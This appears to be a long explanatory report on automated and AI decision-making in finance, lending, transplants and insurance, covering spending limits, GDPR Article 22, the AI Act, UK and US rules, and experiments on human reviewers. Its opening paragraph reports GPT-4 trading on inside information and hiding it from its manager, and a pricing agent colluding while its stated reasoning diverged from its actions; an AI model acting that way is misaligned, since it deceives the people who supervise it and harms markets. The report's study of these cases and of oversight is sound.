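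An agent's account of its own trades is a poor basis for supervision. In a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, GPT-4 played a stock trader, acted on inside information and hid this from its manager. GPT-4 is several generations old, and the result is weak evidence of how often current models would do the same. But the survey of trading agents reports a related problem in later research on pricing. The most collusive model wrote openly that it intended to cooperate, but its stated reasoning did not match its actions. The model with the most faithful reasoning still charged more than the competitive price. Supervisors therefore need to compare agents' orders with the market across firms, because one firm's records cannot show whether its agent is coordinating with another's.

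A spending limit need not depend on an agent's honesty. The SEC's rule requires US brokers to block orders that exceed a customer's preset credit or capital limit, whether they come from a person, a formula or a language model. The same principle would suit the hypothetical agent that buys supplies for a hospital. If it may spend £50,000 a month, the payment system should enforce that limit, because a limit that appears only in the prompt works only as long as the agent follows the prompt.

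The system also has to count orders that the hospital has not yet paid for. Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders. If the hospital's agent places ten orders of £8,000 before the first invoice arrives, a check on completed payments would show no spending, though the agent has committed the hospital to £80,000. Requiring a manager to approve any purchase above £10,000 would not catch these orders either. Limits can keep a mistake small, but the agent can still buy the wrong things within them.

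### One client or ten thousand?

A limit caps how much an agent can lose, but someone still has to decide how much risk it should take below that limit. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma assumes that today's artificial agents are not morally responsible and so act as proxies for people. The moral proxy problem is that it is often unclear which people they act for. A program that invests for clients could take the risks each client would choose, or the risks that someone responsible for all its decisions together, such as its designer or a regulator, would choose.

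Thoma gives the example of a choice between £100 for certain and a 50% chance of £300. The gamble is worth £150 on average, but many people would take the £100, and this need not be irrational. They may need the first £100 more than the next £200. Or they may dislike the risk of ending up with nothing, even if every pound is worth the same to them. Designers usually build artificial agents to maximise the average result for whatever goal they set, which rules out this second kind of caution.

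Now suppose the program makes the same choice for 10,000 clients, and each gamble is independent of the others.

| | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| One client receives | £100 | £300 or nothing, with equal chances |
| Average for one client | £100 | £150 |
| Total for 10,000 clients | £1,000,000 | Almost certainly between £1.44 million and £1.56 million |
| Clients who receive nothing | None | About 5,000 |

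The gamble is clearly better for the designer, because the total is almost certain to be at least £1 million. But each client still faces an even chance of getting nothing, and other clients' gains are little comfort to someone who preferred the certain £100.

Thoma argues that if programs follow each client's attitude to risk, the total across all clients will almost certainly be lower, whereas if they follow the designer's, a company or regulator imposes gambles that many clients reasonably reject. Responsibility is also hard to assign, since it seems unfair to blame a client for a choice that only makes sense across thousands of people, or a designer for a poor total that results from respecting clients' caution. One solution is to let clients choose their own risk setting. If a client's preference is unknown, the program could use the most cautious setting that is still reasonable.

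Thoma's main examples are about saving lives, which people cannot share out afterwards as they can money. If the 10,000 clients agreed in advance to pool their winnings, each would get about £150, which even a cautious client should prefer to £100. An investment fund can therefore avoid much of the dilemma, but a program that manages separate accounts cannot, unless its clients agree to share. A client who faces many small gambles of this kind can also afford to take them, because their own gains and losses will tend to even out.

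The lender in the earlier example takes the designer's view when it approves everyone with a default risk below 14.3%. That is reasonable because it makes many loans, and its profits and losses go into the same accounts. Someone with only $10,000 to lend might sensibly refuse the applicant with the 11% risk, although the expected profit is $222.

All of this assumes that the gambles are independent. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that trading agents with similar training data, or the same underlying model, may make the same mistakes. If every client's gamble depended on one forecast, there would be an even chance that all 10,000 got nothing, and pooling would not help. Even a correlation of 0.1 between any two clients' results would raise the typical variation in the total from £15,000 to about £475,000, and the gamble could then easily pay less than the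 safe £1 million.

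## When does the law require a human to decide?

Few laws require that a human, rather than a machine, make a decision. EU law forbids some fully automated decisions about individuals but allows wide exceptions. The UK now permits most of them, as long as people can ask for human intervention afterwards. In the US, federal law requires lenders to explain a refusal, whether a person or a machine made it, and a few states go further. The data protection and credit rules apply to fixed formulas, statistical predictors and language models, but the EU's AI Act covers a narrower group of systems.

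### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, treated it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

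There are three exceptions. A controller may automate the decision if:

- this is necessary for a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or
- the person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The court expects a national law that authorises automated decisions to provide the same rights. A controller can base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

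Article 22 therefore rarely guarantees that a person makes the original decision, though it more often guarantees that a person will review it on request. How much it forbids depends largely on how strictly the word "necessary" is read. A lender with thousands of applications a day can say that it needs software to answer them all promptly, but its staff could read them more slowly and at greater cost. A strict reading would stop most automated lending without consent, while a loose one would leave little of the prohibition in force.

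The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objected that the plan would move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. Member states also seemed reluctant. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change. On 21 October, the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on the wider package. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the European Parliament still had to settle its own position before talks between the institutions could begin. The existing Article 22 remains in force.

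### When a score is already a decision

A ban on automated decisions would be easy to avoid if one company could calculate a score and another could call itself the decision-maker. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, supplies lenders with scores from a statistical predictor. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known in the case as OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It would not disclose which facts it had used or how it had weighted them, and it said that its customers made the actual decisions.

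The CJEU held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Nobody disputed that software had produced the credit score without human help. The court held that the score was a decision if it played "a determining role" in whether the lender granted credit. A German court had found that banks refused loans in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low.

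The least obvious part of the ruling, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, is that it treats the score itself as a decision. The blog notes that this step relied heavily on the German court's description of what banks do. The CJEU took it for a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. The bank could not have explained the score either, since lenders generally don't know how an agency calculates it.

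The ruling also makes it harder for a bank to escape the law by employing someone to approve each refusal. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets it as applying even when bank staff take part, because they followed the score in almost every case. That seems right, but the court gave no figure for how often staff must follow the score for the ruling to apply. Staff who depart from it in two cases out of 100 still follow it in almost every case, but staff who depart from it in 30 probably don't. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because a careful reviewer would usually agree with an accurate score.

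### What counts as an explanation

When a decision falls under Article 22, the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the result properly, and a second court then had to decide what a proper explanation would be.

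According to the CJEU's summary of its answer, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Giving the person an algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. One suitable method is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

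Companies often reply that their method is a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that says this must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. A country's law cannot automatically refuse access whenever a trade secret is at stake. By contrast, the Wisconsin court in the Loomis case let the weights in COMPAS stay secret.

This kind of explanation suits a formula or a small predictor, since someone can change one fact and recalculate. It is harder to give for a language model. The model's developer can describe its training, and the lender can rerun the application with a different income. But the model's written reasons may not be the real ones, so a lender that copied them into a letter could breach its duty to describe how it actually made the decision.

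### Human oversight under the AI Act

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which regulates decisions, the EU's 2024 AI Act mainly regulates systems. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

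These rules generally don't require a person to approve each decision. Someone who watches the system and can intervene may be enough, depending on the risk. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people normally have to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud), deciding who is eligible for public benefits, prioritising emergency patients, and helping judges research or interpret the facts and the law. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not a rule, adds that AI may support judges but a human must make the final decision. Most medical AI is high-risk for a different reason, because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment. Kourounis and colleagues expect nearly all AI for organ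 donation and transplantation to qualify as high-risk because it will count as medical device software.

The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, and its recitals exclude software that merely carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging formula would therefore fall outside it, despite the harm it did. The UK liver score, if an EU country used it, would be a borderline case, because statisticians derived its weights from patient records but the software now applies a fixed formula. The GDPR does not distinguish between these two kinds of software.

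Article 14 is also not yet in force for any of these systems. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponing the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second, so the August 2027 start that Kourounis and colleagues gave for transplant software is out of date.

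Even then, a system already on the market can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by a final deadline. A bank that launched a credit model in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without the oversight features that Article 14 requires. It is less clear whether refitting the model to new repayment records each year would count as a significant change.

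Medical AI may never fall directly under Article 14. The July amendment lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where product law already protects people at least as well. The European Commission (2025) had also proposed moving medical devices to Section B of the Act's product list, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in that section, and requirements like those of Article 14 have to come through the product's own legislation. The amendment moved machinery to Section B but not medical devices. None of these changes affects the GDPR, so its Article 22 applies to automated decisions in the meantime.

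### The UK's new rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A controller may now make a significant decision solely by automated means without showing that the decision is necessary for a contract or that the person consented. It must still have a lawful basis for using the data, but it can't rely on the new basis of recognised legitimate interests, which covers purposes such as preventing crime.

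In return, the controller must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rights resemble those EU law attaches to its contract and consent exceptions. For health and other sensitive data, the UK kept a prohibition with exceptions close to the EU's.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the definition has to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. Naming someone on an organisation chart is unlikely to be enough, which matters for the employers who told the ICO that their recruitment software only supported decisions.

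England and Wales has no statute dedicated to AI for judges, but the judiciary has issued guidance, which it updated in October 2025. Judges are personally responsible for anything they issue in their own name. Under the guidance, AI can help with summaries and administrative work but is not recommended for legal analysis or for research that the judge cannot verify. Judges generally do not have to disclose that they used AI, so a litigant may have no way of knowing.

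On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. The immediate concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, rather than automated decisions such as loan refusals. The call created no new rights, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Lenders can therefore still automate loan refusals, which an Act had made easier nine months earlier.

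### Reasons for refusal in the US

The US has no general federal right to a human decision, but lenders have long had a duty to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant the result. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. Writing "Other", as Mistral-7B often did in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, would not be enough either.

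The duty to give reasons is the same whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a language model refused the loan, so a lender that cannot work out why its model refused someone cannot lawfully use that model to refuse loans. If the lender relied on a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles the applicant to a free copy and lets them dispute errors in it. Neither law gives the applicant a right to speak to someone who can reverse the decision.

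Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has prohibited health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another professional competent in the relevant field, must decide after considering the patient's own history and the treating doctor's recommendation. Insurers can still use software to help with these decisions and to speed up approvals, since the Act is aimed at refusals. The Act would cover an insurer's refusal to pay for a transplant, but not a decision about which patient gets an organ.

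California's privacy regulator has also written rules on automated decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare, with which businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. They contain an unusually precise test of human involvement. The reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision,
2. analyse that output and any other relevant information, and
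3. have the authority to make or change the decision.

If the reviewer fails any part of the test, the business must tell people about the technology beforehand and explain its use on request. It must usually also let them opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a person. But the state's privacy law exempts data governed by federal financial privacy law, which excludes much ordinary bank lending.

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one that also starts on 1 January 2027. The new law will require notice when automated systems contribute to important decisions, and will let people who receive an adverse decision correct wrong data and ask for human review. As of December 2026, neither state's general rules on automated decisions are in effect.

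### One loan refusal and one liver offer

The table shows how each law would treat two cases if they arose where that law applies. The first is the loan applicant from the invented scorecard, except that she has missed a payment in the past two years. Her score is therefore 580, below the lender's cut-off of 612, and software refuses her without anyone reading the application. In the second case, software ranks a patient second on the UK's liver list, so a hospital transplants the liver into someone else.

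| Law | Loan refusal | Liver match run |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Prohibited unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or she consents | Unsettled for patients whom the software passes over |
| EU AI Act | Oversight rules from December 2027, if the scorecard counts as AI | Oversight rules from August 2028, if the software counts as AI and as a medical device that needs outside assessment |
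| UK GDPR | Allowed, with a right to human intervention | Unsettled, with stricter conditions because it uses health data |
| US federal law | Allowed, with specific reasons | Computer matching required, and surgeons may decline |

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR clearly covers the loan, because the recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If the lender can rely on an exception, it must still give the applicant an explanation. It could tell her that she would have scored 620 and got the loan if she had missed no payments. In the US, the lender could give late payment as the principal reason without saying whether she would have got the loan had she paid on time.

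Suppose the lender hires someone to confirm each refusal. The employee sees only "580: refuse" and a button, and can't open the application or approve the loan. This arrangement would fail California's test and almost certainly the UK's, even though a person takes part in every case. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 likewise require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. If the employee could read the whole file and approve the loan, the lender could reasonably call the software decision support. In the EU, a credit agency that supplied the score might still have made an automated decision of its own if the lender's staff nearly always followed the score.

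The liver offer is harder to classify. A surgeon considers the case of the patient at the top of the list and accepts or declines. No one considers the patient in second place, who hears nothing. The ranking could be a decision about this second patient, or only preparation for the surgeon's decision about the first. The CJEU rejected a similar argument from SCHUFA, that its score was only preparation, because a preparatory step can settle the result. Surgeons decline many offers, so the ranking determines who gets the liver less reliably than a low credit score determines a loan refusal. But if the surgeon accepts, the second patient goes without the liver solely because of the ranking.

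The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account. If a court found that the ranking was a solely automated decision, NHS Blood and Transplant would need either each patient's explicit consent or both a basis in law and a substantial public interest. It could probably cite its statutory role in allocating organs. Patients would also have a right to information and a way to contest the decision, neither of which Sarah Meredith had when she discovered how her score worked.

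Even a successful challenge could not recover a liver that surgeons had already transplanted, whereas a lender can reverse a loan refusal the following week. The challenge could only correct the patient's record, or the formula, before the next donor liver became available.

By contrast, the US National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 requires a national system that matches organs and patients "through the use of computers" and according to established medical criteria. Federal regulations require allocation policies to rest on sound medical judgement and to let a transplant programme decline an organ. Under these rules, a computer ranks the patients, people set the criteria, and doctors make the final decision to accept an organ.

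### Forbidding automation or allowing it with safeguards

EU and UK rules on automated decisions differ more for loans than for liver transplants. Both prohibit such decisions by default when they use health data. For an ordinary loan, an EU lender has to identify an exception before it automates the decision, whereas a UK lender can automate first and respond to people who object.

That difference matters most to people who never object, such as the Robodebt recipients who never saw the letter. A prohibition lets a regulator stop an unlawful system without waiting for a complaint. It gives people little protection if the regulator lacks staff or if a click on "I agree" counts as explicit consent. Once an exception applies, an applicant in Germany has much the same rights as one in Britain.

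Supporters of automation can reply that most decisions are routine and that applicants often prefer a quick answer. Requiring a person to read every application would raise costs and delay loans that nobody disputes. This argument is stronger for automating approvals than refusals, and California's law for health insurers makes roughly that distinction. The distinction would not work for organs, because offering an organ to one patient means refusing it to another.

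Both approaches also give companies an incentive to add a human reviewer, because they can owe customers less if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. The right to human intervention then no longer applies. This is fair if the reviewer really decides. If the reviewer only appears to decide, applicants gain nothing and lose the right to contest the decision, unless they can prove what happened inside the company. The US duty to give reasons for refusing credit avoids this problem because it applies whoever decided, so adding a reviewer doesn't exempt a lender. However, a US lender can refuse an applicant without ever letting her put her case to a person.

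## Does a human reviewer make the decisions better?

Laws that reward human review are based on the assumption that a person will catch the machine's errors and add few new ones. Experiments support this when the person is better at the task than the machine, and mostly contradict it when the machine is better. Review can also become a formality, as disputes over US health insurance show. The tools in these studies range from a fixed list of approved medical tests to bail scores and language models.

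### When review lowers the number of errors

Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 10% of them wrong. A reviewer catches half of the 100 errors but wrongly reverses 2% of the 900 good decisions. Fifty of the original errors remain and the reviewer adds 18, so the total falls to 68. In general:

Share of decisions that are wrong after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × r

Here *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *r* is the share of its good decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Review lowers the total error rate if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × r. The table applies this formula to four invented cases.

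| Errors before review | Errors caught | Good decisions reversed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 (50%) | 18 (2%) | 68 |
| 100 | 50 (50%) | 72 (8%) | 122 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 (50%) | About 20 (2%) | About 30 |

The reviewer in the last row is as careful as the one in the first, but makes the results worse because the machine makes so few errors. This reviewer has no net effect on the results when the machine gets just under 4% of cases wrong. A hospital could therefore appoint a reviewer who improves the results at first but makes them worse after a few software updates reduce the machine's errors.

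If all errors are equally bad, review helps only if more than half of the reversals are right. But if wrongly refusing a treatment is five times as bad as wrongly paying for one, a reviewer who only overturns refusals helps as long as more than one in six reversals is right.

A poor reviewer may do better by looking at fewer cases. Suppose the 200 cases the software is least certain about contain 60 of its 100 errors. If the reviewer who reverses 8% of good decisions checks only those cases, they catch 30 errors and add about 11, so the total falls to 81. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would raise it to 122. Checking only the uncertain cases works only if the software tends to be less certain about the decisions it gets wrong.

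### People and AI in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper compared groups using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

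People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination usually did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse (g = −0.54). Both patterns appeared in one experiment that used the same design for each task and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each.

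| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. For example, someone who can hardly recognise a fake review is unlikely to notice when the machine's advice about a review is wrong.

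The same researchers now use AI agents to find new studies and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes the October 2026 run, which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, the people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the results include the AI's performance alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

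Neither average is much of a guide to a particular hospital or court, because results vary enormously between experiments and many come from laboratory tasks. The baseline is also slightly too high because it uses the human or the AI, whichever did better alone. That depends partly on chance, and an institution has to choose between them before it knows the result. Still, newer AI has not removed the problem.

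In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Other features of those experiments may explain the result, but it makes sense. In most of the older experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. The UK's liver scheme divides the work. Software compares hundreds of patients, and a surgeon judges whether a particular liver suits a particular patient.

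### Judges who override a bail score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. A statistical predictor gave each defendant points for facts such as age and previous convictions, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

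A judge might override the score only because they want to release more people, which would not be an error of prediction. So the researchers compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 83 with the lowest scores. Some of those 83 had stayed in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved. The researchers estimated this from other judges' records, which was possible because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

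On average, the overrides raised misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The other 10%, about six judges, beat the score. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on bail had been arrested for a serious violent crime. They detained more low-risk defendants, and misconduct did not measurably fall.

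The judges in this city generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The study therefore tests how well judges can improve on a score by reading a report, and they might do better after talking to the defendant. The study also counts arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed the advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct changed little. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Advice to be lenient made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases, apparently because judges risked less blame for a mistake if they had followed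 a recommendation.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, and commission errors when they follow wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

A 2025 trial tested for commission errors among 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the others got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Doctors with unaltered recommendations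 scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all of that difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted the model. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors who sometimes get bad advice do worse than doctors who get no advice. Hospitals would also be unlikely to use a model that was wrong in half of all cases. Doctors who used a more reliable model would see fewer errors, but might check its advice less.

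Doctors can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 US doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

Experience helps reviewers resist wrong advice, but it is unclear how much. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammogram study in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, but some later ones were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the同 figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports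 an experiment in which wrong advice from a language model did not reduce doctors' accuracy, even when the model explained it convincingly. Laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21% when the model was wrong and rose by about 13% when it was right.

Unlike most patients, a radiologist who has looked at a scan can check a model's explanation against it. The form of the explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists benefited most from step-by-step reasoning and were more likely to follow wrong advice when the model listed several possible diagnoses.

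*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial of a way to get doctors to check the right cases. In the trial, 72 doctors worked through six cases with advice from GPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate the model usually was, along with a red, amber or green rating for each piece of advice, produced by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Much like the list of uncertain cases in the invented example, the ratings directed the reviewer's limited attention to likely mistakes.

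### Reviewers and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The experiment involved 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. Each was shown 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had already done a task that showed how productive or trustworthy they were. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

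One group had no AI. A second had advice from a "fair" statistical predictor that ignored gender and nationality. The third had advice from a "generic" predictor that used both, and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, but its members were just as likely to follow the advice as the second group were to follow the fair system's.

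Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic system, they discriminated against women.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the reviewers showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow automated advice, rather than automation bias. Even when a system's advice clearly favored one applicant, reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. But the generic system made the reviewers' collective choices discriminatory. Checking only for automation bias is therefore too narrow a test of whether oversight works, because advice that people usually resist can still shift thousands of decisions in the same direction.

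In an American hiring experiment, reviewers seem to have followed biased recommendations more closely, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Reviewers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also brought their own preferences. A bank that adds a reviewer to remove a predictor's bias therefore needs to measure bias in the final decisions, because testing the predictor alone would miss any bias the reviewer adds.

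### When people have caught the errors

Some reviewers catch a system's mistakes. Green cites a study of a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many errors by a predictive tool that scores reports of neglect and abuse. The Parliament Magazine mentions similar results from child welfare experts in the UK and notes that users easily spotted many of ChatGPT's early factual errors. In Australia, tribunal members recognised that Robodebt's averaging could not prove a debt.

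These reviewers had information the system lacked. A child welfare worker may know the family, and the tribunal members knew what the law required. Unlike some reviewers, they also had to look at the case.

### Insurance claims and 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained records of how the insurer Cigna did this. Its system, PXDX, used a fixed list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for each illness. If a claim did not match the list, the software marked it for refusal, and a company doctor signed refusals in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

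At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 70 doctors over the two months. The doctor's signature corresponds to the third row of the invented table, where the reviewer reverses no decisions and the number of errors stays the same.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. If 100 of every 1,000 refusals were wrong and those patients appealed at that rate, appeals would correct at most five. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test. Cigna first upheld the refusal because he had no record of a deficiency, which the test was meant to detect. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified.

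Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody is denied care. A former executive replied that Cigna had been paying these claims before it introduced the system. Cigna's documents support him in at least one case. When the company considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it was paying every claim for the test. It estimated that after the change it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

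Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023, alleging that it refuses claims in bulk, Healthcare Dive reported. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable", according to The Hospitalist.

The dispute over UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns pressure on reviewers more than speed. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program, nH Predict, to project how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. Patients and their families allege that the company used these projections instead of doctors' judgement to end payment for nursing care. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the projected length, or about five hours for a 20-day stay.

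UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* repeats a spokesperson's statement to the publication that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and coverage depends on federal criteria and the terms of the plan.

The judge dismissed several of the claims but let two contract claims proceed, because UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions, and how managers evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommended care (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company does not have to disclose the program's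 source code, data or rules. A Senate investigation mentioned in the order found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That increase does not show who made the decisions, and the court has not yet decided that question.

The case is still far from trial. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 2026 to submit expert evidence for a class action. In August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026).

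### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that most evidence suggests people cannot do the oversight these policies require. He also argues that relying on a safeguard that does not work makes it easier for governments to adopt systems they should have improved or rejected.

Green uses the Loomis case as an example. The Wisconsin court had doubts about the COMPAS risk score but relied on judges' discretion to address them, and it upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it anyway. He points out that a score has no purpose if it may only support decisions that judges would have made without it. To improve sentences, it has to influence them, and then its flaws matter.

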